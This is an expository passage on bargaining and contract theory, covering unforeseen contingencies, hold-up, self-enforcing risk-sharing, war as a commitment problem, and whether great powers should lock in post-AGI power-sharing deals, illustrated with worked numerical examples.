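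Schipper also asks why an agent should trust her old odds once she has learned that the list of possibilities behind them was defective. He shows that even a small doubt can change them. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a forecast that gives two outcomes equal odds and 10% confident in a second forecast that gives them odds of 2 to 1, and she always acts only on the forecast she finds most likely. She then discovers a distinction that she had missed. The first forecast might extend to the longer list in ten ways, each with 9% of her confidence, while the second extends in only one way and keeps its 10%. She switches to the second forecast, so her odds change from equal to 2 to 1, although she extended every forecast by Karni and Vierø's rule.

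Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later relaxed the rule so that a discovery can also rule out possibilities the agent had taken seriously. The experimental evidence is thin. Schipper reports that in a 2017 test he and a co-author could not reject the assumption that attitudes to risk stay the same, but their subjects had only discovered extra outcomes in some lotteries. An update that quadruples the machine's output might make Alice and Bob rethink much more than extra lottery outcomes would.

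### Hold-up and the right to decide

A gap in a contract can do damage before anything unforeseen has happened, because the parties expect to bargain over it later. For example, a manufacturer will need a new part next year, but neither it nor its supplier can describe the part yet. The supplier can spend $60,000 now on flexible tooling that will let it make the right part at no further cost. The part will be worth $100,000 to the manufacturer, so the investment would leave the two firms $40,000 better off in total.

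Their contract sets no price for the part because they can't yet specify what the part will be. Next year they will bargain over the $100,000, and either can walk away with nothing. Both care only about money, so the Nash solution splits it evenly. The $60,000 for tooling does not affect the split, because the supplier will already have spent it whether or not the firms reach a deal. The supplier would get $50,000 after spending $60,000. It can foresee this, so it does not buy the tooling. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

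Parties who can't list every decision can still agree on who will have the right to make the ones they leave out. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's influential paper *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) called this right residual control and identified it with ownership, since owners may use their assets in any way they haven't signed away.

Suppose that making the part requires a large press, and that the supplier can use the tooling to serve another customer only if it, rather than the manufacturer, owns the press. As owner, the supplier could earn $40,000 from the other customer, which gives it a fallback in next year's bargain. The firms split the remaining $60,000 equally, so the supplier gets $70,000 in all and the tooling is worth buying.

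But ownership strengthens one party's position by weakening the other's. Suppose that the manufacturer could also spend $30,000 on training its staff, which would add another $50,000 to what the firms can earn together. If it owned the press, it could keep $30,000 of that even without a deal. With a deal, it would get that $30,000 plus half of the remaining $20,000, so it would pay for the training. If it didn't own the press, it would get only $25,000, which is less than the training costs. Joint profit is therefore $40,000 if the supplier owns the press and $20,000 if the manufacturer does. Neither arrangement reaches the $60,000 that both investments would bring. Grossman and Hart advise giving control to the party whose investment matters more and accepting some loss from the other's underinvestment.

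Residual control would also settle who gets the extra machine time. Suppose Alice and Bob had agreed that she would get 6.67 hours and he would get 3.33, with any other time left to the machine's owner. If Alice owned the machine, she would now have 36.67 hours. If Bob owned it, he would have 33.33. They would have no reason to trade afterwards, because any hour one gained, the other would lose. The frozen weights had the same effect as making Alice the owner, although nobody had decided that she should be. Constitutions also often leave a question open and name who will decide it.

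### Can parties contract over payoffs alone?

The supplier could not describe the part, yet it knew exactly what the part would be worth and how the later bargain would go. Tirole (1999) described this as a tension in the theory of incomplete contracts, which assumes that the parties are highly rational but find it costly to foresee or describe what may happen. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued that if the parties are rational enough to forecast their payoffs, the gaps in their descriptions often do not matter.

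They give a simple example of such a contract, which would work for the two firms. The supplier waits until next year to describe a part. The manufacturer then either accepts it and pays $100,000, or refuses it and pays nothing. The supplier gains nothing by offering a useless part, because the manufacturer would refuse it. The supplier receives the full value of the right part, so it buys the tooling. To share the profit, the supplier can pay the manufacturer $20,000 when they sign.

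In the general version, the parties also number their future options without naming them, and write down the payoffs they want in each case. When the situation arises, one party lists the options that actually exist, matches them to the numbers and reports what each option is worth to both sides. Getting that party to report honestly is difficult, so Maskin and Tirole designed an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each party does best by reporting truthfully and following the rules.

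Suppose the supplier claims that an option is worth $30,000 to it, and the manufacturer suspects that the true figure is higher. The manufacturer can challenge the claim, which forces the supplier to choose between the option and $31,000 in cash. If the supplier takes the option, its claim was false, and it pays a large penalty. If the challenge fails, the manufacturer pays a large penalty to a third party. Because both sides can foresee these penalties, the supplier reports the true value at the start and the manufacturer doesn't challenge it. In a simpler version, one party proposes a single action and the other accepts it.

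Maskin and Tirole's result requires that both parties can put probabilities on their future payoffs, that both learn the facts when the time comes, and that a court can check whether an option is feasible. The contract must also treat two situations alike if the parties' preferences are the same in both.

One of their examples shows what this last condition excludes. A worker makes a widget that may turn out well or badly, but it is always blue if he made an effort and red if he did not. Parties who foresaw this could pay him for blue widgets and protect him from bad luck with the quality. If they did not foresee it, no later procedure can make up for that, because neither party's preferences over what to do with the widget depend on its colour, so their choices would not reveal it.

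Renegotiation can also undermine the contract. Suppose the manufacturer refuses a good part. Under the contract no trade takes place, which wastes $100,000, so both firms would accept a new deal at $50,000. The manufacturer will therefore refuse the part, and the supplier, expecting this, does not buy the tooling.

Oliver Hart and John Moore's reply, *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), relies on both renegotiation and complexity, as does Ilya Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999). Renegotiation alone would not be enough, because if only one part could ever be the right one, the firms could fix its price now and oblige the manufacturer to buy it, leaving nothing to renegotiate. With a thousand possible parts, a contract that names one will almost certainly name the wrong one. The firms could let the supplier choose the part later and oblige the manufacturer to pay, but the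 supplier might then threaten to deliver something useless. If the manufacturer had the choice, it could demand something extremely expensive. In each case the firms would end up renegotiating. Both papers show that, as the number of possible goods grows, the best contract in models of this kind does hardly better than no contract at all.

One of Maskin and Tirole's two answers to the problem of renegotiation was that rational parties could bind themselves not to renegotiate. For example, they could register the contract publicly and add a clause that lets either party collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second deal. Each would then have a reason to betray any new agreement. Hart pointed out to them that the parties might still get around such a ban by trading through a middleman.

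Their other answer is that the procedure can survive renegotiation if the parties are even slightly risk-averse. Fines to a third party fail because the two firms would rather make a new deal and keep the money. Instead, a failed challenge could trigger a coin toss in which the loser pays the winner $1 million. The toss heavily punishes a manufacturer that dislikes risk, while a supplier that doesn't mind risk neither gains nor loses on average. The firms might agree to cancel the toss, but if the stakes are high enough, a manufacturer that made a false challenge still ends up worse off than if it had been honest.

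The two sides therefore disagree mainly about enforcement and attitudes to risk. Maskin and Tirole's argument requires that the parties can either rule out renegotiation or expose a risk-averse party to very large random penalties. Hart, Moore and Segal assume that renegotiation cannot be ruled out, that the parties are indifferent to risk, and that there are a great many possible goods. Their assumptions look closer to ordinary commerce, where renegotiation is common and few firms would accept such large random penalties. Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation matters in practice but say that it still lacks a rational explanation. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin (2002) calls the literature's insights into ownership valuable and objects only to some of its theoretical foundations.

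Both sides of the debate assume that everyone can forecast payoffs, and this matters more for Alice and Bob. In Segal's model and in Hart and Moore's, the difficulty comes from the number of possibilities, which is closer to a computational limit than to an unforeseen situation. Maskin and Tirole's theorem would help Alice and Bob if they had failed to imagine the software update but had allowed for the chance that something would quadruple their hours. They could then have agreed on 8.33 hours for Bob without knowing what the cause might be. If the larger total had never occurred to them either, the theorem would not help, because they would have had no payoffs to write down.

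Alice and Bob could still have written a clause that doesn't depend on a forecast. The Nash solution gives Bob a third of the hours whatever the total, so "Bob gets a third of whatever the machine yields" would have given him 3.33 hours out of ten and 13.33 out of forty. This exposes him to variation that Alice could have absorbed without being worse off, but it protects him from a far larger error. The clause works only while hours remain a good measure of what they both want. If the update had instead allowed a new kind of job that was enormously valuable to Alice and useless to Bob, a third of the hours could have been a very poor split for both.

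### When one party has thought of more than the other

Now suppose Alice knows the update has an even chance of arriving, but Bob has never considered it. If she tells him, they will agree on 8.33 hours for Bob, and she can expect an average of 16.67. If she keeps quiet, Bob will willingly sign the old deal, and she can expect an average of 21.67, which is five hours more.

Emel Filiz-Ozbay studied this kind of silence in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (2012). In her model, an insurer knows of risks that its customer has not thought of, and it decides which of them to make her aware of by mentioning them in the policy. She shows that in some equilibria the insurer deliberately offers an incomplete contract, so a gap in a policy need not mean that both sides overlooked something. Competition among insurers who know about the same risks makes customers more aware, since a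 rival can win business by covering what the first insurer left out. A customer who has just heard of a risk must still decide how likely it is, and Karni and Vierø's rule would not give her that probability. Bob has the further problem that Alice has no rival who might tell him about the update.

Bob might respond by searching for gaps himself before he signs. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009), Tirole assumes that this kind of thinking takes effort and finds that parties may do too much of it. In his model, a buyer and a seller have an available design that may be wrong for the buyer. If the buyer discovers this before signing, they save the cost of adjusting the design later. The buyer also avoids paying the seller to agree to the change. That payment would only move money between them, but the buyer counts avoiding it as a gain when deciding how hard to think, so contracts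 can be too complete as well as too incomplete.

In the machine example, there is no real saving. If Bob discovers the update before he signs, he gains five hours and Alice loses five on average. Under the frozen weights, every hour was already used efficiently, so whatever he puts into the search is a net loss for the pair.

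## What happens to an agreement that nobody can enforce?

Suppose Alice and Bob do learn about the software update before they sign. They agree that Bob will get 8.33 hours whether the machine yields ten hours or forty, and that Alice will get the rest. Once they know the yield, one of them will want to drop this plan. If it is ten hours, Alice gets 1.67 under the plan but would get 6.67 from a fresh Nash bargain. If it is forty, Bob gets 8.33 under the plan but would get 13.33 from a fresh bargain.

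Either Alice or Bob can force a renegotiation by refusing to let the machine run until they agree on a new split. If each does this whenever they would gain from it, Bob loses his insurance. His expected utility falls from 2.89 to 2.74, while Alice's average stays at 16.67 hours.

Alice and Bob would both do better by promising never to reopen the deal. If Bob always got 8 hours, for example, Alice would average 17 hours and Bob's utility would be 2.83, both higher than if they bargained afresh. But when there were ten hours to divide, Alice would get 2 hours by keeping her promise and 6.67 by breaking it. If she and Bob will never deal with each other again, she has no reason to keep it.

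### When repetition is enough

People who expect to meet again have something to lose by reneging. Under what economists call limited commitment, each party stays in a deal only while staying is at least as good for it as leaving, counting the future as well as the present. This condition, called the participation constraint, must hold for every party at every date, whatever has happened so far. The party most likely to violate it is the one who is currently lucky, because the deal requires that party to give something up now.

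Suppose two farmers, Carol and Dan, can't store grain. Each season one of them harvests 1.5 tonnes and the other 0.5, and a fair coin flip determines which. Each farmer's utility is the natural logarithm of the tonnes they eat. If they split the total harvest evenly, each eats 1 tonne every season and has a utility of 0. If they don't share, each has a utility of 0.405 in a good season and −0.693 in a bad one, which averages −0.144. Sharing therefore raises each farmer's average utility by 0.144 a season.

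If Carol has the good harvest and keeps all of it, she gains 0.405 units of utility this season. If Dan then never shares with her again, she loses 0.144 on average in every later season. Her discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of utility next season, and it is lower if she is impatient or thinks she and Dan may soon part. Valued today, the future losses add up to 0.144 × δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 0.405 only if δ is about 0.74 or more. If δ is that high, the farmers can share fully without enforcement.

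Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proves a general version of this condition for two parties in symmetrical positions. An even split is the easiest form of complete risk sharing to sustain, because any other split gives one party a smaller share and a stronger reason to leave. So if an even split can't be sustained, complete sharing is impossible. He also shows that complete sharing becomes easier to sustain if the parties grow more averse to risk, or if their incomes become riskier within the same range, because being without the agreement is then worse.

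The figure of 0.74 depends on the farmers needing each other every season. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) considers two households, each with a one-in-ten chance of losing half its income in any period. They need a discount factor above 0.965 to share fully, and below 0.855 they cannot share at all. Helping a partner still means giving up a lot of income, but each household is unlikely to need help itself, so the promise of future help is worth much less.

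An agreement can also collapse when life outside it improves. Suppose a charity tops up the grain of any farmer without a partner to at least 0.6 tonnes. Carol and Dan would then need a discount factor of at least about 0.89 to share fully. If they were less patient, the charity could leave them worse off even though they never used it. Ligon and colleagues find that savings can have the same effect, because a household with a full store loses less by leaving. But stored goods can also help sustain the agreement if households deposit them with each other as a bond.

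Patience may also not be enough to sustain a deal over the machine. Suppose the machine yields ten or forty hours each week, at even odds. Once either party reopens the deal, they bargain afresh every week from then on. If the deal could be enforced, Bob would get 8.33 hours a week and Alice would average 16.67. But Alice also averages 16.67 hours if the deal collapses, so however patient she is, she loses nothing in the future by reopening it in a ten-hour week. Bob can give her a reason to keep the deal only by sharing some of the benefit he gets from being insured. If he takes 7.92 hours a week instead, both can keep to the deal with a discount factor of about 0.92.

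### Utility weights that move

Less patient parties can still have some insurance. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, found the best arrangement for a firm that is indifferent to risk and a worker who dislikes it, when either can walk away at any time and hire or work at a fluctuating market wage. Around each market wage there is a range of contract wages at which both sides would stay. The contract wage does not change as long as it lies within the current range, and otherwise moves by the smallest amount that brings it back inside.

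Alice's attitude to risk is like the firm's, and Bob's hours are like the worker's wage. A discount factor of 0.9 is just too low to sustain a steady allowance, so the best they can do is give Bob 6.9 hours in ten-hour weeks and 9.0 hours in forty-hour weeks. This is far steadier than the 3.33 and 13.33 hours he would get if they bargained afresh each week. To give Bob 6.9 and 9.0 hours, a manager who maximises Alice's utility plus a multiple of Bob's would have to set that multiple at 5.25 in ten-hour weeks and 6.00 in forty-hour weeks.

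Ligon and colleagues extend the rule to two households that may both dislike risk, and state it in terms of the ratio between what an extra unit of consumption is worth to each. This is also the ratio of the utility weights that would lead a merged agent to choose the same division. With full enforcement, the ratio would never change. Without enforcement, each situation has a range of ratios at which both parties are willing to stay. The parties keep last period's ratio if it lies in the current range. Otherwise, they move to the nearest end of the range, where the party tempted to leave is just willing to stay.

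For Carol and Dan, logarithmic utility makes the weights easy to read, because a merged agent would divide the grain in proportion to them.

| Discount factor | Farmer with the good harvest eats | Other farmer eats | Weight on the lucky farmer, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 0.55 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 2.3 |
| 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
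| 0.74 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

At 0.60, the merged agent gives Carol 1.8 times Dan's weight after she has a good harvest, and gives Dan 1.8 times Carol's weight after he has one. A patient pair of farmers and an impatient pair would therefore need merged agents with different weights, even if both pairs had the same tastes and harvests.

Somebody has a good harvest every season in this example, so it doesn't show what happens to the weights when nobody is tempted. Suppose we add a third kind of season, in which both farmers harvest 1 tonne, and make all three equally likely. Full sharing now requires a discount factor of 0.81. If theirs is 0.75 and Carol has a good harvest, she keeps 1.10 tonnes and gives Dan 0.40. If they both harvest 1 tonne the next season, the previous season's ratio is still within the range, so it doesn't change. Carol again eats 1.10 tonnes and Dan eats 0.90,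 although they grew the same amount. This continues until Dan has a good harvest, which shifts the weights in his favour.

Moving the weights back as soon as the temptation had passed would make matters worse. If Carol and Dan returned to an even split whenever their harvests were equal, Carol would agree to give up only 0.35 tonnes in her good season, because she would lose the extra 0.10 tonnes she gets in ordinary seasons as part of her return for helping.

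Ligon and colleagues compare this pattern to credit. Dan receives 0.40 tonnes when he is short and repays 0.10 in each ordinary season that follows. Unlike an ordinary debt, what Dan owes does not accumulate. If Carol has another good harvest while Dan is still repaying, she gives him another 0.40 tonnes and his later payments stay the same. If Dan has the next good harvest, the rest of his debt disappears and Carol starts to repay him. Whenever a party's participation constraint binds, the terms from then on depend only on the situation at that point, not on anything that happened earlier.

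### A merged agent whose members can leave

A manager who acts for members free to leave therefore cannot use a fixed pair of weights. She still maximises a weighted sum in each period, but the weights depend on who last had to be offered more to stay, so she needs to know the current weights as well as the current options. If Carol and Dan each harvest 1 tonne in two seasons, for example, their manager might correctly give Carol more in one season and Dan more in the other.

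The weights the members agreed at the start also lose their influence. Suppose Carol and Dan again face two kinds of season, have a discount factor of 0.8, and start with a bargain that gives her 1.2 tonnes every season and him 0.8. The first time Dan has a good harvest, he would rather leave than accept 0.8. His share has to rise to 0.97, and it stays there permanently because neither of them is tempted to leave again at that split. Carol's weight relative to Dan's therefore falls from 1.5 to 1.07 after his first good harvest.

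Kocherlakota proves that this happens in general. If the parties are patient enough for some full-sharing arrangement to survive, every efficient arrangement eventually settles at one, after which the lack of enforcement no longer matters. If they are less patient, their fortunes keep fluctuating, and the long-run pattern is the same whatever terms they started with. The published version of his paper, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (1996), also shows that incomplete sharing is always wasteful in the long run if the parties are patient enough for full sharing to survive, and always optimal if they are not.

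The outcome also depends on who can leave. If Dan can leave and Carol cannot, his weight rises each time he is tempted to go and never falls. In Kocherlakota's model, his share rises until no harvest could make him want to leave. Members of a merged agent would therefore have good reason to keep an exit open and make it look attractive. When Alice had a fallback worth two hours, the Nash solution gave her 7.33 hours instead of 6.67. She would therefore give up as much as 0.67 hours to acquire a fallback she never meant to use, although that effort would be wasted for the pair.

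Under limited commitment, Carol's weight goes up after a good harvest, when she needs grain least, because she could then most easily do without Dan. So the weights don't reflect how much each person's interests matter, which is what moral philosophers who derive a weighted sum usually want.

In a group with many members, those who aren't currently tempted to leave all give up part of their shares to keep those who are. In the model of Ligon and colleagues, if households have the same constant degree of relative risk aversion, the shares of all the untempted households fall at the same rate, so none of them suffers an extra penalty for a bad harvest. But a large group also has more ways to break up. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, points out that the standard theory is inconsistent because it assumes that a whole group can coordinate on a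 deal but that a few members who leave it cannot. If ten farmers share their grain and three of them have good harvests, those three could leave and insure each other. A merged agent would then have to keep every such subgroup, as well as every individual member, willing to stay.

### Why a threat of punishment may fail

Carol shares her grain because she expects Dan to shut her out for ever if she doesn't. But Dan too would lose 0.144 a season if he carried out the threat, and by the next season both of them would gain by starting again. If Carol expects him to relent at once, she can keep her whole harvest without losing anything, and Dan can do the same when his turn comes, so neither would ever share.

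A milder punishment may not be enough to sustain full sharing. If Dan shut Carol out for five seasons, full sharing would require a discount factor of about 0.81 instead of 0.74. If he shut her out for only two, no amount of patience would be enough, because she would lose at most 0.29, less than the 0.405 she had gained. *Sharing Risk Efficiently under Suboptimal Punishments for Defection* (Saunders 2007) studies what efficient sharing looks like when the parties cannot rely on the harshest punishment.

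Ligon and colleagues describe a punishment that does not hurt the person who imposes it. After a breach, the parties keep sharing, but on the efficient terms that are worst for the offender. If Carol breaches, she then does no better than she would alone, so she has as much reason as before to behave. Dan receives the best terms that she could accept, so he would refuse any proposal to change them. Because these terms waste nothing, the parties have no joint reason to cancel the punishment.

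This answer assumes that Dan can hold on to those terms when he and Carol next talk. But Carol still has bargaining power. She can refuse to take part unless he offers her a share of the gains, and the Nash solution would give her one whatever she did last season. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Miller, Olsen and Watson, 2020) models parties who bargain again in every period, whether they have behaved well or badly.

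In the main example, a manager employs a worker. At the start of each period, the two can revise their contract and pay each other. The worker then chooses whether to make an effort. They divide the gains from each negotiation according to the Nash solution, with fixed bargaining powers. If the talks fail, the relationship continues. Neither pays the other, the worker does whatever both expect of her in a period without agreement, and they expect to agree in the next period.

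Past behaviour therefore cannot alter the total that they share, because they always negotiate their way to the highest total they can sustain. But it can change how they divide that total by altering the disagreement point, which is what happens within the relationship if talks fail. Suppose effort costs the worker $50 and brings the manager $100, the manager always notices shirking, and the two have equal bargaining power. If the worker has behaved well, they expect her to do nothing in a period without agreement. An agreement is then worth $50 to the pair, and they split this equally by setting her pay at $75. If she shirked in the last period, they expect her to work without pay to regain her standing. The manager then gets his $100 even if the talks fail, so she cannot bargain for any pay.

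Shirking saves the worker $50 now but costs her $75 in the next period, so she will make the effort if her discount factor is at least two thirds. If the manager could credibly threaten to end all cooperation, one half would be enough. Renegotiation therefore makes this relationship harder, but not impossible, to sustain. The difference comes from bargaining power, because the worker gets only half of the gains when she behaves and so has less to lose than if she could get all of them.

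The model also lets an outsider, such as a court, enforce some of the terms. Miller and colleagues consider contracts that set how closely the manager monitors the worker. Monitoring costs money, and the best contract specifies mild monitoring in the current period and intense monitoring in all later ones. When the next period comes, the parties renegotiate and again postpone the intense monitoring. It would take effect only if talks failed, and it makes failure worse for a worker who has shirked. Miller and colleagues see a parallel in workplaces that have strict formal attendance rules but apply them loosely.

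For Alice and Bob, too, the outcome depends heavily on what happens while they argue. Each could reopen the 8.33-hour plan because the machine stood idle until they agreed. If its owner kept running it on the old plan until both consented to a change, Alice would gain nothing by refusing the plan in a ten-hour week. The plan already uses every hour, so Bob would have no reason to consent to a different one.

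### War as a commitment problem

War destroys lives and resources, so two states that know how a war would probably end could both gain by dividing the stakes accordingly instead of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and argues that rational states fail to reach them for two main reasons. They may have private information about their own strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may know everything relevant and still be unable to commit to the settlement.

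A small example shows how war can break out even when neither side has secrets. Two states dispute a province that will yield $10 billion this year and $10 billion next year. If they fight, each spends $1 billion, and the winner keeps whatever revenue is still to come. This year the stronger state would have an 80% chance of winning. If it fights now, it can expect 80% of the $20 billion, minus the $1 billion it spends, which is $15 billion. The weaker state can expect $3 billion. Both could do better by dividing the $20 billion peacefully, with $16 billion going to the stronger state and $4 billion to the weaker.

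But the weaker state is rising, and both sides know that it would have a 70% chance of winning a war next year. It could then expect 70% of $10 billion, minus $1 billion, from fighting. It will therefore accept no less than $6 billion next year, which leaves at most $4 billion for the declining state. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's revenue, the declining state gets only $14 billion from peace. It can expect $15 billion from war, so it attacks. To prevent this, the rising state would have to promise more of next year's revenue than it will then have any reason to give.

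No division of the province's revenue avoids the war, although both states know every number and both would prefer a split of $16 billion and $4 billion. This result requires a large and sudden change in the states' chances of winning. If the rising state's chance of winning next year were 50%, it could demand only $4 billion, and the declining state could get up to $16 billion from peace. Peace would also be possible if the rising state could pay an extra $1 billion or more this year from other funds.

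Carol and Dan could solve a similar problem because each was sometimes the lucky one. The farmer who gave up grain received more weight later, and the other had reason to honour that because they still wanted insurance. But the declining state would have to collect its compensation when its rival is stronger and has less to gain from honouring the deal.

The same reasoning covers cases in which nobody's long-run strength changes. If whoever strikes first has a large advantage, a state that holds back passes that advantage to its opponent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) credit Robert Powell with showing that this amounts to a large, rapid shift in power. Power can also shift when states bargain over something that affects later bargaining, such as a mountain pass, because a state that concedes it today is weaker in every future round. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum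 post, applies Fearon's two reasons to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. This conclusion holds only if rivals expect a sudden and very large shift while they can still counter it by force.

Some scholars thought that indivisible stakes, such as a holy city, were a separate cause of war. Powell (2006) argues that these are also commitment problems. Suppose the two states value such a city at $20 billion and would face the same odds and costs of war as they do this year. They could draw lots for it, with an 80% chance for the stronger state. The draw would be worth $16 billion to the stronger state and $4 billion to the weaker one in expectation, which both prefer to fighting. But if the weaker state won, the stronger one could attack and expect $15 billion. The loser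 therefore won't accept the result, which is also the problem with the lotteries in Nash's bargains.

The theory explains how wars begin better than how they end. A state that fights because it cannot trust a promise about next year has no obvious reason to stop fighting and accept another promise. Leventoğlu and Slantchev see this as a gap in all existing versions of the argument, because most wars end in some kind of settlement long before either side loses the ability to fight.

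## Should the parties settle early or wait until they know more?

Alice and Bob could agree on a steady allowance for Bob because neither yet knew whether the machine would yield ten hours or forty. Once they know, every extra hour for one means an hour less for the other, and it is too late to insure Bob. Similarly, a householder and an insurer can both gain from a policy before a fire but not after it.

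Settling early also has a drawback, because the parties know less when they sign. Bob's average utility is 2.89 if he settles early with both cases in mind, and 2.74 if he waits and bargains over whatever turns up. But it was only 1.83 when he and Alice fixed their manager's weights before either had thought of the software update. Compared with waiting, settling early therefore leaves him 0.15 better off if his list of possibilities is complete and 0.91 worse off if it is not. On these figures, he should wait if he sees more than about a 14% chance that he has missed something this important and that the early terms would be this bad for him.

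### Two powers and one winner

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, examines the same trade-off for agreements between states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paper is about the period around an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself. One country might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take almost all future resources.

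Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining that advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will have 1. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so a rise from 10 units to 100 matters as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning gives a utility of 4 and losing gives 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as having 100 units for certain. An even split would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

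If the United States has probability *p* of winning, the gamble is worth 4*p* to it. A guaranteed 5,000 units is worth 3.70, so it will accept an even split only if *p* is at most about 92%. China wins with probability 1 − *p*, so it will accept only if *p* is at least about 8%. Outside that range, the favourite would rather gamble than split evenly, although a less equal deal could still suit both countries.

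| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Least China would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At 90%, China would accept as little as 2.5 units, though the Nash solution would give it about 1,150.

These figures depend heavily on how much the powers dislike risk. With Bob's square-root utility, the gamble at even odds would be worth 2,550 units instead of 100, and both powers would accept an even split only if *p* lay between about 30% and 70%. A power that cared only about its expected resources would gain nothing from the deal. The range for logarithmic utility would also shrink, to between 15% and 85%, if the loser kept 100 units instead of 1.

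Forethought argues that the powers should make a deal as early as they can, even if one is already ahead. They can't expect their shared estimate of the odds to move in a particular direction, because if they did they would already have revised it. But the surplus falls more after news that makes the odds more lopsided than it rises after equally strong news that makes them more even. Suppose *p* is 80% and is equally likely to move to 65% or 95%. The surplus is now 8,409 units. If they wait, it will become either 9,577 or 3,689, for an average of 6,633.

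That fall overstates what the powers would lose by waiting if they will still make a deal afterwards, since they would still have all 10,000 units to divide and would lose only their certainty about the terms. Suppose that whenever they deal, each gets the least it would accept plus half the surplus. If they wait, the United States will get either 5,186 or 8,154 units, a gamble it values the same as 6,503 units for certain. China will get either 4,814 or 1,846, which it values the same as 2,981 for certain. These certain amounts add up to 9,484, so an immediate deal would save them the equivalent of 516 units. They would lose far more if they waited and never made a deal.

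On the same numbers, the United States has a reason to stall. Under this rule it would get 5,789 units today, but waiting is worth 6,503 to it. China would have to offer it better terms to settle now, and could do so out of the 516 units. In Forethought's analysis, too, the favourite gains from holding out unless the other side compensates it for settling early.

An early deal must also last until the uncertainty resolves. At that point, a power that could take everything would give up 5,000 units by honouring an even split. Forethought proposes several ways to enforce the deal, many of which rely on AI, and is more hopeful than not that some would work.

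### Objections to early deals

Forethought considers two other kinds of early deal. In one, the parties are unsure how large the total will be, and the party that minds risk less insures the other, as Alice insured Bob. In the other, they are unsure which moral view is right. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that resources will do 100 times as much good as usual, and Ben does not care whether they do. Each will have 50 units either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if the stakes turn out to be high, in return for 6 of hers if they don't. His expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4, and the good she expects to do nearly doubles, from 545 to 1,040.

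The main objection to settling early is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them. Forethought distinguishes this from the ordinary regret of losing a fair bet, which may still have been sensible to make. The worry is that people will later see that they reasoned badly even given what they knew. They might sell a claim on future resources because they can't imagine wanting so much, or bet on a moral view that they would have dropped after more thought.

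Some people will also understand the stakes sooner than others. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little money. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

Forethought suggests several safeguards. People might have to show that they understand a deal before signing it, or society might bar them from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim. Judges or AI systems could void deals that were clearly unwise when made. This last safeguard is hard to get right because losers will always be tempted to call bad luck a mistake, and if judges believe them, the deal no longer insures anyone.

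Judges might also apply a different standard of fairness once they know who has lost. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people most often chose the option that gave fair chances while the outcome was uncertain, then switched to the one that gave fair results once the outcome was known. People varied, but further tests suggested that the most common attitude was a consistent preference for applying a simple rule of fairness at each stage.

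Forethought concludes that there is "a surprisingly strong case" for enabling at least some early deals, and would start with a small set of the most promising ones. It most favors power-sharing deals between great powers, which it also considers the hardest to arrange. It considers deals relatively safe when people stake only resources they already own, and riskier when they commit large shares of future income or political influence.

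The objection about wisdom seems weaker for power-sharing than for private sales. Someone who sells a claim on the future has nothing left to use if their values change, whereas a power with half of all resources can still spend them on whatever it comes to care about. A deal for equal shares also needs no forecast of the total, just as a third of the hours would have protected Bob whatever the machine yielded. But Forethought generally defends early deals on the grounds that they benefit the parties and hurt nobody else. That may not hold when two powers divide the future between them, because other countries could also claim some of those resources.

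### Bargaining rules and timing

Some bargaining rules give the same result whether the parties settle early or wait. Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981) proves two theorems about rules that select a point from each convex, comprehensive set of possible utilities. Roughly, a set is comprehensive if parties who can reach certain utilities can also reach lower ones.

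- **Theorem 1:** a linearity condition, together with Pareto optimality, implies that the rule must be utilitarian.
- **Theorem 2:** a concavity condition, together with Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, implies that the rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

A utilitarian rule here maximises a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights, and independence of irrelevant alternatives is another name for contraction independence. Myerson interprets the other two conditions as being about timing. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two problems the parties face. They can agree on a plan for both before the toss, or wait and apply the same rule to whichever problem arises. Linearity means that everyone's expected utility is the same either way, while concavity means that settling before the toss leaves nobody worse off than waiting. The table shows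 Alice's average utility, followed by Bob's, under three rules applied to their machine when ten and forty hours are equally likely.

| Rule | Settle before they know the yield | Wait until they know |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with 3.65 on Bob | 21.67 and 1.83 | 21.67 and 1.83 |
| Egalitarian | 4.38 and 4.38 | 4.27 and 4.27 |
| Nash solution | 16.67 and 2.89 | 16.67 and 2.74 |

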